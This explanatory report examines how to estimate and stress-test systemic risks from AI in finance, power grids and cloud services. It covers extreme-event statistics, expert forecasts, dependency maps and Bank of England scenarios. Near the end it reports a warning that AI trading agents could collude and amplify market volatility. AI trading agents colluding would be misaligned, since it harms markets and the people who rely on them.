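False reports made without AI have moved markets more. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce explosions at the White House, and the same index briefly fell by about 0.9 per cent. In April 2025, a false report that the US president was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs sent shares up by several per cent before the White House denied it. Both reports were short texts, and traders seem to react more to a trusted source, or to news that would matter greatly if true, than to a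 convincing picture. AI can still add to the danger by making false material cheap to produce in large amounts.

In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, an apparently AI-generated picture of serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster appeared online. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains for about an hour and a half until inspectors had found the bridge undamaged. The hoax delayed 32 trains. Stopping them was sensible, since a short delay does far less harm than a derailment. But inspectors could not check fifty bridges in a night, so a larger hoax might close much of a railway or persuade its managers to ignore a genuine report.

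False claims could also start a bank run. In a British study by the research groups Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper (2025), a third of bank customers who saw AI-generated claims that their money was unsafe said they were extremely likely to move it. The study did not measure actual withdrawals, and people do not always do what they say they will. No AI-generated rumour is known to have caused a bank to fail.

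The Pentagon and Lancaster hoaxes did little damage because somebody could quickly check the facts and tell the public. Both steps become harder when communications fail. In ITU's cable scenario, rumours spread about which banks still have cash, and nobody can reliably correct them. In the heatwave scenario, the main emergency alert system is down, and many people never receive the official message. In such conditions, a hoax that would normally last a few minutes could go uncorrected for days.

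## Can anyone estimate the probability of a failure that has never happened?

Analysts can always estimate the probability of a failure that has never happened. They can count the years without one, multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it, extrapolate from smaller failures, or ask experts. For a catastrophic failure caused by AI, these methods give either a loose upper limit or estimates that differ by several orders of magnitude. Most of the uncertainty comes from the assumptions behind the calculations.

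### Twenty years without an event

Suppose a country's payment system has run for 20 years without a nationwide failure lasting more than a day. We can apply the rule of three, a shortcut medical researchers use when a drug trial turns up no case of a suspected side effect. If n trials produce no event, the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of an event in one trial is about 3/n. Counting each year as one trial gives a limit of about 3/20, or 15 per cent a year.

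The rule comes from asking how high the yearly probability p could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of 20 quiet years in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which equals 5 per cent when p is 13.9 per cent. The shortcut gives a slightly higher figure because it is accurate only for records longer than about 30 years. The limit means only that a higher risk would have given a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The true risk may be far below the limit, or even zero.

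It takes about 300 years without a failure to bring the limit down to 1 per cent a year, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1 per cent. Pooling the records of 50 countries with 20 such years each gives 1,000 country-years and a limit of 0.3 per cent, provided that the countries' systems are alike and fail independently. If they all rent the same cloud service, one fault could stop many of them at once, and the evidence is worth much less than 1,000 separate trials.

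*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions raise problems when applied to AI. Companies may not record AI's part in an outage, as the disputes at Amazon showed. The period of observation is also short, because the rule works only if conditions stay the same. If the payment system's operators gave AI agents control two years ago, only those two years count as trials of the present system, and the exact limit rises to 78 per cent a year. The earlier years are still useful evidence about hazards that the agents did not change, such as floods.

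Treating the limit as an estimate would make every new system look dangerous just because it is new. In drug regulation, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make unobserved side effects seem more frequent than they are. Laplace's rule of succession instead estimates the probability of a failure in the next year as 1/(n + 2) after n years without one, or 4.5 per cent after 20 years. But it assumes that every probability from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely before any evidence came in, which makes little sense for a failure that engineers have worked hard to prevent.

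### Multiplying the steps

Engineers can also divide a failure into steps. An event tree starts with a fault and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. A fault tree starts with the final failure and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Both methods suit systems such as nuclear plants, where serious accidents are rare but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures.

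One path through an event tree for AI in banking might have four steps:

1. During the year, a fault in a widely used model causes wrong actions at many banks.
2. Automatic limits fail to stop those actions.
3. Staff cannot switch to a fallback in time.
4. The disruption lasts long enough to harm the wider economy.

The probability of the whole path is the product of the probabilities of its four steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose experts can only place each of these within a tenfold range, from 0.05 to 0.5. The probability of the whole path then lies between about 6 in a million (0.05⁴) and about 6 in a hundred (0.5⁴), which is a ten-thousandfold range.

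A single figure from the middle of that range can mislead. If each step is equally likely to have a probability of 0.05 or 0.5, 11 of the 16 possible combinations give a result of about 6 in 10,000 or less. But the average over all 16 is 57 in 10,000, because a few combinations give much higher results. Two analysts who agree about every step could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of nine if one gives the median and the other gives the average.

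Dependence between steps is easy to miss. An analyst who considers each step separately might give each of the four a probability of 0.1, for a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. But the fault that defeats the automatic limits might also cut staff off from the equipment they need, as happened to engineers at Rogers. If this raises the probability of the third step to 0.8, the combined probability rises to 8 in 10,000. If the longer outage also raises the probability of the fourth to 0.5, the combined probability reaches 40 in 10,000.

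A tree also leaves out any path that nobody thought of. Before November 2025, a tree for Cloudflare's bot model would probably have had a branch for wrong scores, but perhaps none for a data file too large for the program to read. If the known paths add up to 1 in 10,000 and an overlooked path has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the true total is 11 times the estimate. Too much detail can also make the estimate too low. People hesitate to call any step almost certain, so an analyst might split a quite likely path into ten steps, give each a probability of 0.8, and get only 11 per cent for the whole path.

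The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used such trees to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later involved a small leak and mistakes by operators, both of which the study had identified as important. Engineers later used the method more widely. A tree can show which safeguard most needs attention even when its overall risk estimate is doubtful.

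### Extrapolating from smaller failures

Statisticians use extreme value theory to estimate how often to expect a flood larger than any on record. For many kinds of data, the sizes of events above a high threshold u approximately follow the formula

P(size > u + y, given size > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here y is the amount by which an event exceeds the threshold, σ sets the scale of a typical excess, and ξ (xi) measures how heavy the tail is. A higher ξ makes extremely large events more likely.

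Suppose a region has ten service outages a year that last more than an hour, and σ is one hour. The formula then gives these frequencies for longer outages:

| ξ | More than 10 hours | More than a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Once in 8 years | Once in 50,000 years |
| 0.5 | Once in 3 years | Once in 700 years |
| 0.7 | Once in 1.7 years | Once in 90 years |

Ten years of records would contain about 100 outages. If the true value of ξ is 0.5, an estimate from 100 outages would have a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95 per cent interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. That interval is wider than the range of ξ in the table, across which the frequency of a week-long outage varies more than 500-fold.

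Extrapolation also requires large events to come from the same process as small ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give asteroids as an example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and large asteroids obey the same physics, so they can use the frequency of small impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones that nobody has ever seen.

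Services may behave differently in large failures than in small ones. A short outage may involve one broken server, while a week-long one may happen because engineers have lost access to their own network or nobody remembers the manual procedure. In the power-line records that Dobson and colleagues studied, extrapolating from typical cascades would have underestimated the frequency of cascades of ten or more lines by a factor of about 17. Outages from before a company adopted AI also provide no data on failures that only AI can cause.

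### Asking experts

When records and models are not enough to estimate a probability, analysts ask experts. Structured elicitation makes the experts' estimates more reliable by following a fixed procedure. The organisers define the event precisely and collect estimates privately, so that nobody follows the most senior person. In the Delphi method, the experts then read one another's anonymous reasons and can revise their estimates. Other methods give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.

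A good forecaster should be well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

In late 2025, a three-round Delphi study surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks from AI (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). For each risk they assessed, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. Assuming that companies and governments added no new safeguards, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. The average for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks was 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 15 to 27.5 per cent. This interval describes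 uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, and the real probability could easily lie outside it. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

The study cannot provide a probability of infrastructure collapse. On the severity scale published by MIT FutureTech, a catastrophe can be a continental collapse of infrastructure, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or a total surveillance state. The experts had to choose the most severe of ten kinds of harm, so a high rating might have nothing to do with infrastructure. Readers also cannot combine the probabilities of the 18 risks. If each risk had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent, but Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because the risks are probably correlated.

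The best-known forecasts of AI catastrophe are about extinction. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less.

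The institute then brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, and asked them to find the source of their disagreement. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1 per cent and the concerned group's was 25 per cent. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 0.12 per cent and 20 per cent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

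Track records do not show which group to trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk. Even a long record would reveal little about skill with very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1 per cent. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show reliably which was better.

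### Forecasts closer to a systemic outage

None of these extinction forecasts estimates the risk of a systemic outage, which could be severe without threatening humanity's survival. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two more relevant questions: dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, and *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked a similar question in *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public broader questions for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

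| Event | Source | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country, widely attributed to an AI cyberattack, before 2025 | dschwarz and will_aldred | About 1% | Did not happen |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure in a G20 country by a state's AI-enabled cyberattack, before July 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 4% | Did not happen |
| AI malfunction causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, before 2032 | Metaculus | 75% | Open |
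| AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | Open |
| AI-related catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity, by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute | Experts 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid | Open |

The thresholds explain much of the variation. The crash of one airliner could kill 50 people without impairing the air transport system, so the 62 per cent forecast covers many events that would not be systemic. Forecasters explaining how such an event might happen most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, but the institute did not publish a separate probability for either. RAND's question counted outages as short as two hours but excluded accidents and attacks by ordinary criminals.

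The two forecasts with known results are also hard to judge. Even if the true probability of the attack in RAND's question had been 20 per cent instead of 4, there would still have been an 80 per cent chance that no attack would occur. Testing such forecasts properly requires many similar questions. Rose Hadshar, who worked with the institute on its tournament data, found only limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to AI or to events unlike those they usually predict.

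Small changes in a question's wording can have large effects on experts' forecasts. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts' median date for AI matching humans at all tasks was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of human labour was 2116.

Forecasts of harm also depend on forecasts of AI progress, on which informed people disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. But most of the panel's forecasts imply much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert's probability of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 0.08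 per cent if AI progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid. A mistake about the speed of progress could therefore change the estimate about twelvefold.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A published probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it is not. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

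P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a million. A reader is 99 per cent sure that the report's argument is sound, and thinks the probability would be one in a thousand if it were not. The reader's estimate should be

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. About ten-elevenths of that comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so refining its calculation would make little difference.

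Assuming a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get. They also examine a safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, far above the risk it was meant to rule out.

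After the collider had run for five years, researchers found a flaw in its safety case. The case relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw does not always raise the estimated risk.

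An unknown error in a probability estimate close to zero can make the estimate far too low but only slightly too high. A physicist who had studied the safety of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole would cause a disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate itself.

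The correction is easy to apply to AI. Two AI services that are each down 1 per cent of the time will both be down at once 0.01 per cent of the time if their faults are independent, and 1 per cent of the time if they always fail together. An analyst who is 90 per cent sure that the faults are independent, and thinks that otherwise the services always fail together, should expect both to be down 0.109 per cent of the time, about 11 times the figure for independent faults.

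The probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound is usually a guess. If the reader of the safety report changed that guess from one in a thousand to one in ten, the overall estimate would rise from 11 in a million to about 1,000 in a million. The formula shows that a very low estimate is not robust, but it cannot give a reliable one.

A second argument can help more. If it is independent of the first and also has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, both will be flawed in only one case in 10,000, which lowers the estimate to about 1.1 in a million. But two assessments that use the same incomplete list of suppliers can both be wrong for the same reason, just as two payment systems that run the same faulty software can fail together. Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether a model of disasters correctly predicts smaller, more common ones, and asking a separate team to argue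 that the danger is real.

### Should governments use such numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters cannot base them on past cases, because no past event is similar enough, or on a theory, because there is no equivalent of the physics used to predict asteroid impacts. They have to rely on personal judgement, which varies by orders of magnitude, and nobody can check it against results. Calling these judgements probabilities makes them seem more reliable than they are.

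They also give reasons to expect exaggeration, which they find more persuasive than the reasons to expect underestimates. People who believe that AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score, a popular scoring rule, imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster may prefer to guess high.

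Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is political as well as statistical. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's intuition is not enough. They favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They do not object to forecasts of more ordinary matters, such as AI's economic effects.

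The main argument for estimating such a probability is that a government has to decide what to do even if it refuses to give a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, disputed and based on qualitative judgement, but argues that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is one of the options. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch, although they had no large statistical trials to support the warning. The managers still had to decide, and launching meant treating the risk as acceptable.

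A decision about whether to prevent a failure can imply an estimate of its probability. Suppose a backup payment system would cost $10 million a year and would prevent an outage costing $10 billion. A government that rejects the backup because it costs more than the expected loss is treating the outage as less likely than 1 in 1,000 a year, even if its officials say the probability is unknowable.

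A reader commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if the estimates are so unreliable, the two cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The reader also asked whether policies should make sense if the risk is high, as well as if it is negligible. Another reader noted that governments need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which they cannot learn from a single probability of disaster. Saeri and colleagues did ask experts about a world with "pragmatic and cost-effective" safeguards but did not specify them, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

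The reply shows that decisions involve probabilities, but it does not make anyone's estimate more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism also applies most strongly to extinction. Outages of payment systems, power grids and cloud services have closer precedents, and engineers understand many of the parts, even if they do not know how often AI will make those parts fail together. Where ignorance remains, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends asking for Belief and Plausibility as well as a probability.

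Whether a rough estimate is good enough depends on the decision. The estimated probability of the four-step path for AI in banking ranged from 6 in a million to 6 in a hundred. If a safeguard were worth its cost only when the probability exceeded one in five, this estimate would be enough to reject it. For the backup payment system, the threshold of 1 in 1,000 falls well inside the range, so the estimate is too rough for that decision, and a more precise-looking figure from the same evidence would not help.

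## What can stress tests and scenarios reveal?

Analysts can work out what would happen if a particular failure occurred, even when they have too little evidence to estimate its probability usefully. Stress tests and scenarios can show which services would stop, how the damage would spread and where a safeguard would help. They don't estimate how likely the failure is, so a severe result isn't evidence that it will happen. Reassuring results apply only to the events tested.

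### Mapping who depends on whom

In dependency mapping, an analyst records what each organisation needs to operate, then what each of its suppliers needs, and so on. Suppose five banks handle all of a country's payments. They use AI from three vendors to check payments for fraud, and no payment can leave a bank without this check.

| Bank | Share of payments | AI vendor | If the vendor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
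| A | 30% | X | All payments stop |
| B | 25% | X | Staff check half of the payments with older software |
| C | 20% | Y | All payments stop |
| D | 15% | Y, with Z as a backup | The bank switches to Z |
| E | 10% | Z | All payments stop |

All three vendors run on the same cloud provider. The analyst removes one supplier at a time and adds up the payments that stop. Losing vendor X stops 42.5 per cent of the country's payments, losing Y stops 20 per cent, and losing Z stops 10 per cent. Losing the cloud provider stops 87.5 per cent, because only bank B can work without AI.

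The banks' own records would probably list only their vendors, so an analyst who relied on those records would put the worst single failure at 42.5 per cent. Bank D would look especially safe because it pays for a second vendor, but that backup is useless when the cloud provider fails.

A map leaves out any link that nobody has recorded. Vendors X and Y might have models that miss the same new type of fraud, just as the Google and Writer models gave the same wrong answers, and nobody could find that shared weakness in a contract. Anyone relying on the map also has to assume that a backup can handle the extra work. Vendor Z might cope with bank D's payments but crash if bank C's arrived as well.

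A single bank has little power to find out what its vendors depend on. In Britain, the Treasury can designate suppliers as critical to the financial system, which lets financial regulators oversee their services. In her April 2026 letter, Breeden said the Treasury had not yet designated any but was gathering evidence. Bruce reported for Reuters that a minister expected the first decisions that year.

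*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers) reports that the Bank of England concluded in November, from outages at Microsoft and Google's cloud services, that financial firms should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software. The five banks could try to follow this advice by each hiring a second vendor, but that would not protect them if the cloud provider used by all three vendors failed.

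### From first losses to second-round losses

In a stress test, analysts then estimate how people and firms would react to the failure and what further losses those reactions would cause. Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have used such tests mainly to check whether banks could survive a deep recession, but the same steps work for an AI outage.

Suppose the five banks normally send one another $10 billion a day, and the cloud provider fails for two days. The first losses can be worked out from the map, and they come to $8.75 billion of unsent payments each day. Bank B still sends $1.25 billion a day, but it receives nothing, because the other four banks can receive money but cannot send it. If bank B starts with $2 billion in cash, it runs out after 1.6 days. From then on, no payments move between the banks, even though bank B's staff and software are still working.

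Its managers might not wait that long. If they stop paying when half the cash is gone, payments end late on the first day. If the central bank lends them money, payments can continue throughout. The scenario and the first losses are the same in every case, so the assumed reaction determines the second-round loss.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged communications in New York, which kept some banks from sending payments and left others short of cash. The Federal Reserve lent banks about $45 billion the next day. A stress test that left out this lending would have predicted a much worse outcome, while one that assumed it would happen could have missed the danger.

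A stress test estimates the losses in one scenario, given one set of assumed reactions. Organisers can make these assumptions more realistic by asking firms how they would react. The Bank of England did this in an exercise that ended in 2024. Over several rounds, firms said what they would do, learned how others had responded and then answered again. The exercise found that some funds were counting on loans that banks would have been unwilling to make. But firms can only say what they expect to do, and a firm that uses AI agents may not know how the agents would behave in conditions they have never encountered.

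### Starting from the collapse

A reverse stress test begins with the outcome and searches for ways to reach it. The analyst might define collapse as the loss of more than half of all payments, then look for the smallest sets of failures that would cause it. In the five-bank example there are three:

- the cloud provider alone (87.5 per cent)
- vendors X and Y together (62.5 per cent)
- vendors X and Z together (52.5 per cent)

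Losing Y and Z together stops only 45 per cent of payments. One possible repair, moving vendor X alone to another cloud provider, is easier to see from this list than from the original map. A failure of the old provider would then stop 45 per cent of payments, and a failure of the new one 42.5 per cent. No single failure would cause a collapse, although two of the three vendors would still share a provider.

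This approach suits AI because the analyst does not have to predict what goes wrong inside the model. A bad update, a fire or an attack on the cloud provider would stop the same payments. However, the search covers only the links on the map. If vendors X and Y share a flaw that nobody knows about, one trigger would be enough for the second route instead of two. The list also depends on the analyst's threshold for collapse. At 40 per cent, the failure of vendor X alone would count.

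### The Bank of England's AI scenarios

The British Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England to run AI-specific stress tests and accused it of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden rejected the accusation in her April letter. She said the bank was studying a range of ways AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, to check that its wider stress tests covered enough possibilities. It was also working to add AI scenarios to tests of firms' cyber defences and operations. A task force of firms and authorities had already published two cyber scenarios for firms to test themselves against, both involving attackers who use new AI tools.

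By June the emphasis had moved towards failures at several firms at once. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers, Breeden (2026) said authorities should treat such failures as more likely and improve their tools for testing the effects. She also asked whether key firms need completely separate backup systems, and whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during an outage, as a Ukrainian programme has planned for since 2022. Either measure would change the result in the five-bank example if the backup did not use the same cloud.

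The bank is studying herding with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as fund managers. Researchers will compare how the models and managers that follow fixed rules divide money among investments. The managers that follow fixed rules serve as a control group. If both kinds of manager sell together after the same news, the cause may be the market's rules and not the language models.

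According to an outline of BIS's *Project Logos*, the researchers also want to find out what makes the agents act alike, whether stress amplifies the effect and which interventions change it. Breeden suggested exploring interventions such as goals that take account of public policy, or a market-wide "kill switch" that would limit or stop trading.

No results from the project appear to be public yet. Once published, they should help identify designs that make herding more or less likely. The researchers will need to test many designs, because the two kinds of AI in the ECB experiment behaved so differently.

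Since April, the bank has mostly published evidence about exposure. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey that the bank and another regulator released in October. Of 196 firms, 86 per cent used AI, up from 75 per cent in 2024, although the two surveys covered different firms and questions. Among the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80 per cent had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. This updates the April finding that firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk.

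In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England judges that more capable AI agents have made cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat, and that common technologies and providers are making financial firms more interconnected. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered how agents at different firms might respond to similar information. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that committee member Jonathan Hall had warned earlier that month that trading agents could collude and amplify volatility. These are expert judgements about what could happen, so it would be inaccurate to cite them as stress test results.

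### What market prices can measure

Economists also try to measure systemic importance from the prices of financial firms' shares. They start with value at risk, the loss that a firm or system exceeds only in some small share of periods, such as 5 per cent of weeks. CoVaR, which Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed, is the value at risk of the whole system given that one institution is in distress:

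P(system's loss > CoVaR, given that the institution is in distress) = 5%.

"Distress" usually means that the institution's loss has reached its own value at risk. Suppose the system's weekly gains and losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, and their correlation with a large bank's is 0.6. When the bank has an ordinary week, the system has a 5 per cent chance of losing more than 2.6 per cent. When the bank is in distress, that threshold rises to 4.6 per cent. The difference of 2 percentage points, known as ΔCoVaR, measures the bank's systemic importance.

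The difference does not prove that the bank's trouble causes the system's losses, because a recession could hurt both. But for a large bank, analysts at least have many bad weeks to study.

An AI supplier that has never failed has no such record. Its shares may have fallen in some weeks because of disappointing profits or a lawsuit, while its service kept running. If those falls were unrelated to the banks' fortunes, the correlation and ΔCoVaR would both be zero, even if no bank could operate without the supplier. If its shares do not trade, there is no price to use. CoVaR is better suited to assessing the risk that a fall in the value of AI companies will hurt their lenders, but even there old prices may be a poor guide because the companies' borrowing has grown so quickly.

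### How advice can be unsafe when nothing has broken

Stress tests usually start with a failure, but Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, also looks for accidents in which every part works as designed. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw the system as controllers and feedback, and look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Then they ask why a controller might take each of these actions.

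An analyst could use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to examine software that advises a grid operator when to connect capacitor banks, which raise the voltage. The loss to prevent is a blackout, and the hazard is excessive voltage. The analyst asks whether the software could do harm by giving the advice, by failing to give it or by giving it at the wrong time. For continuous actions, the analyst also asks whether stopping too soon or going on too long could do harm. One unsafe action would be to recommend connecting a capacitor bank when the voltage is already too high.

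This could happen on a hot evening in a place like northern Virginia. Demand is heavy and the voltage is low, so the software correctly recommends switching on another capacitor bank. Seconds later, a fault on a line makes the data centres switch to backup power, and the voltage jumps. The software refreshes its measurements only once a minute, so the recommendation stays on the screen. The operator has accepted the same advice every evening that week and accepts it again. The voltage rises further, and more equipment disconnects.

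The sensors, the software and the switch have all done what their designers intended. The accident happens because the software and the operator act on an outdated picture of the grid. Once analysts have found this path, they can turn it into requirements:

- The software withdraws its advice if demand changes sharply.
- The screen shows the age of each measurement, with a voltage reading from a separate sensor.
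- The switch refuses to connect a capacitor bank when the voltage exceeds a set limit.

The last requirement works even if both the software and the operator are wrong, whatever the reason. This is especially useful with a learned model, because engineers may be able to describe a dangerous recommendation without knowing which inputs would produce it.

STPA produces a list of unsafe actions, possible causes and requirements, with no probabilities to show which matter most. It can also miss hazards outside the system the analysts drew. If their diagram ends at the control room, it leaves out the trading software of battery owners, which might respond to the same event by raising the voltage.

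### Dark speculation

A stress test can only cover events that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for inventing AI catastrophes and estimating their cost. It divides catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. The routine is meant to find events in the last group by writing scenarios before they happen. Without such scenarios, people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst possible.

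Their template is an existing exercise in terrorism insurance. The US Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. The Treasury specified the street corner, the time of day, the explosive and the wind direction, so that each insurer could work out which of its customers would make claims.

For AI, one group would write a scenario in similar detail, and a separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would estimate its frequency and cost. The organisers would add these figures to the estimates for other events, publish the result and repeat the process with a new scenario.

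The calculation uses a compound loss model, in which both the number of events and the size of each loss are random. If N events happen in a year and cause losses Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total is

L = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

The expected loss is the average number of events a year multiplied by the average loss per event. The table applies this formula to invented figures for a country's banks. It uses an exponential distribution for loss sizes, the simplest case in the paper, in which small losses are more common than large ones.

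| Event | Average number a year | Average loss | Expected loss a year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vendor outage (observed) | 0.5 | $200 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Long cloud failure (imagined) | 0.01 | $20 billion | $200 million | $2.8 billion |

Including the imagined event triples the expected loss, from $100 million to $300 million, and makes the standard deviation about 14 times as large. An analyst who relied only on the record would therefore underestimate the average loss and, by much more, how bad a year could be. Carpenter and colleagues allow for the chance that the analyst will think of the imagined event anyway. If that chance were one in four, the analyst's estimate would average $150 million, half the full expected loss.

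They want the writers and the underwriters to be independent. Writers need freedom to invent events that seem far-fetched, while underwriters need to be able to say that an event would be terrible but has almost no chance of happening. That is harder for someone who has spent weeks making the story convincing. Independence also prevents a writer from adjusting the plot to justify an estimate already in mind.

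A useful scenario should include at least one point where a person or machine could have prevented the disaster by acting differently. In the cloud example, this might be a bank's decision to keep its older fraud software. Marking such points gives officials something to act on even if they distrust the underwriters' figures.

### Does it correct both complacency and alarm?

Carpenter and colleagues argue that their process can reduce both complacency and overreaction. The case for correcting complacency is stronger, because someone who considers only past events will leave out those that have not happened yet. But their proof compares the analyst's estimate with the process's estimate, not with the true risk. They assume that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. If underwriters consistently exaggerate losses, adding their figures could move the total further from the truth.

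Each new scenario only adds to the total expected loss, so overlapping scenarios can lead to double counting. If ten writers each describe a slightly different cloud failure, and underwriters give every version an expected loss of $200 million a year, the total will be $2 billion for what is one risk. The organisers have to define events that do not overlap, which is difficult when disasters can cause one another. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that people who have worked through many scenarios could become overconfident and underestimate what nobody has imagined.

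The underwriters determine whether the process corrects alarm. In one case Carpenter and colleagues analyse, the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, and a single inflated estimate pushes the total over the threshold at which a regulator would delay or ban AI. An analyst who had never taken part in the process might avoid that mistake. In another case, calm underwriters lower their frequency estimates as the stories become more extreme, and the process works as intended.

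Underwriters have to lower their probability estimates a long way to stop a more severe scenario from raising the expected loss. Suppose a scenario writer turns the $20 billion cloud failure into a worldwide one that costs $2 trillion. If underwriters judge it to be a tenth as likely, at 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected annual loss rises from $200 million to $2 billion. It falls below $200 million only if they put the probability under 1 in 10,000 a year. As with forecasts of extinction, no realistic track record could show whether they judge such small probabilities well.

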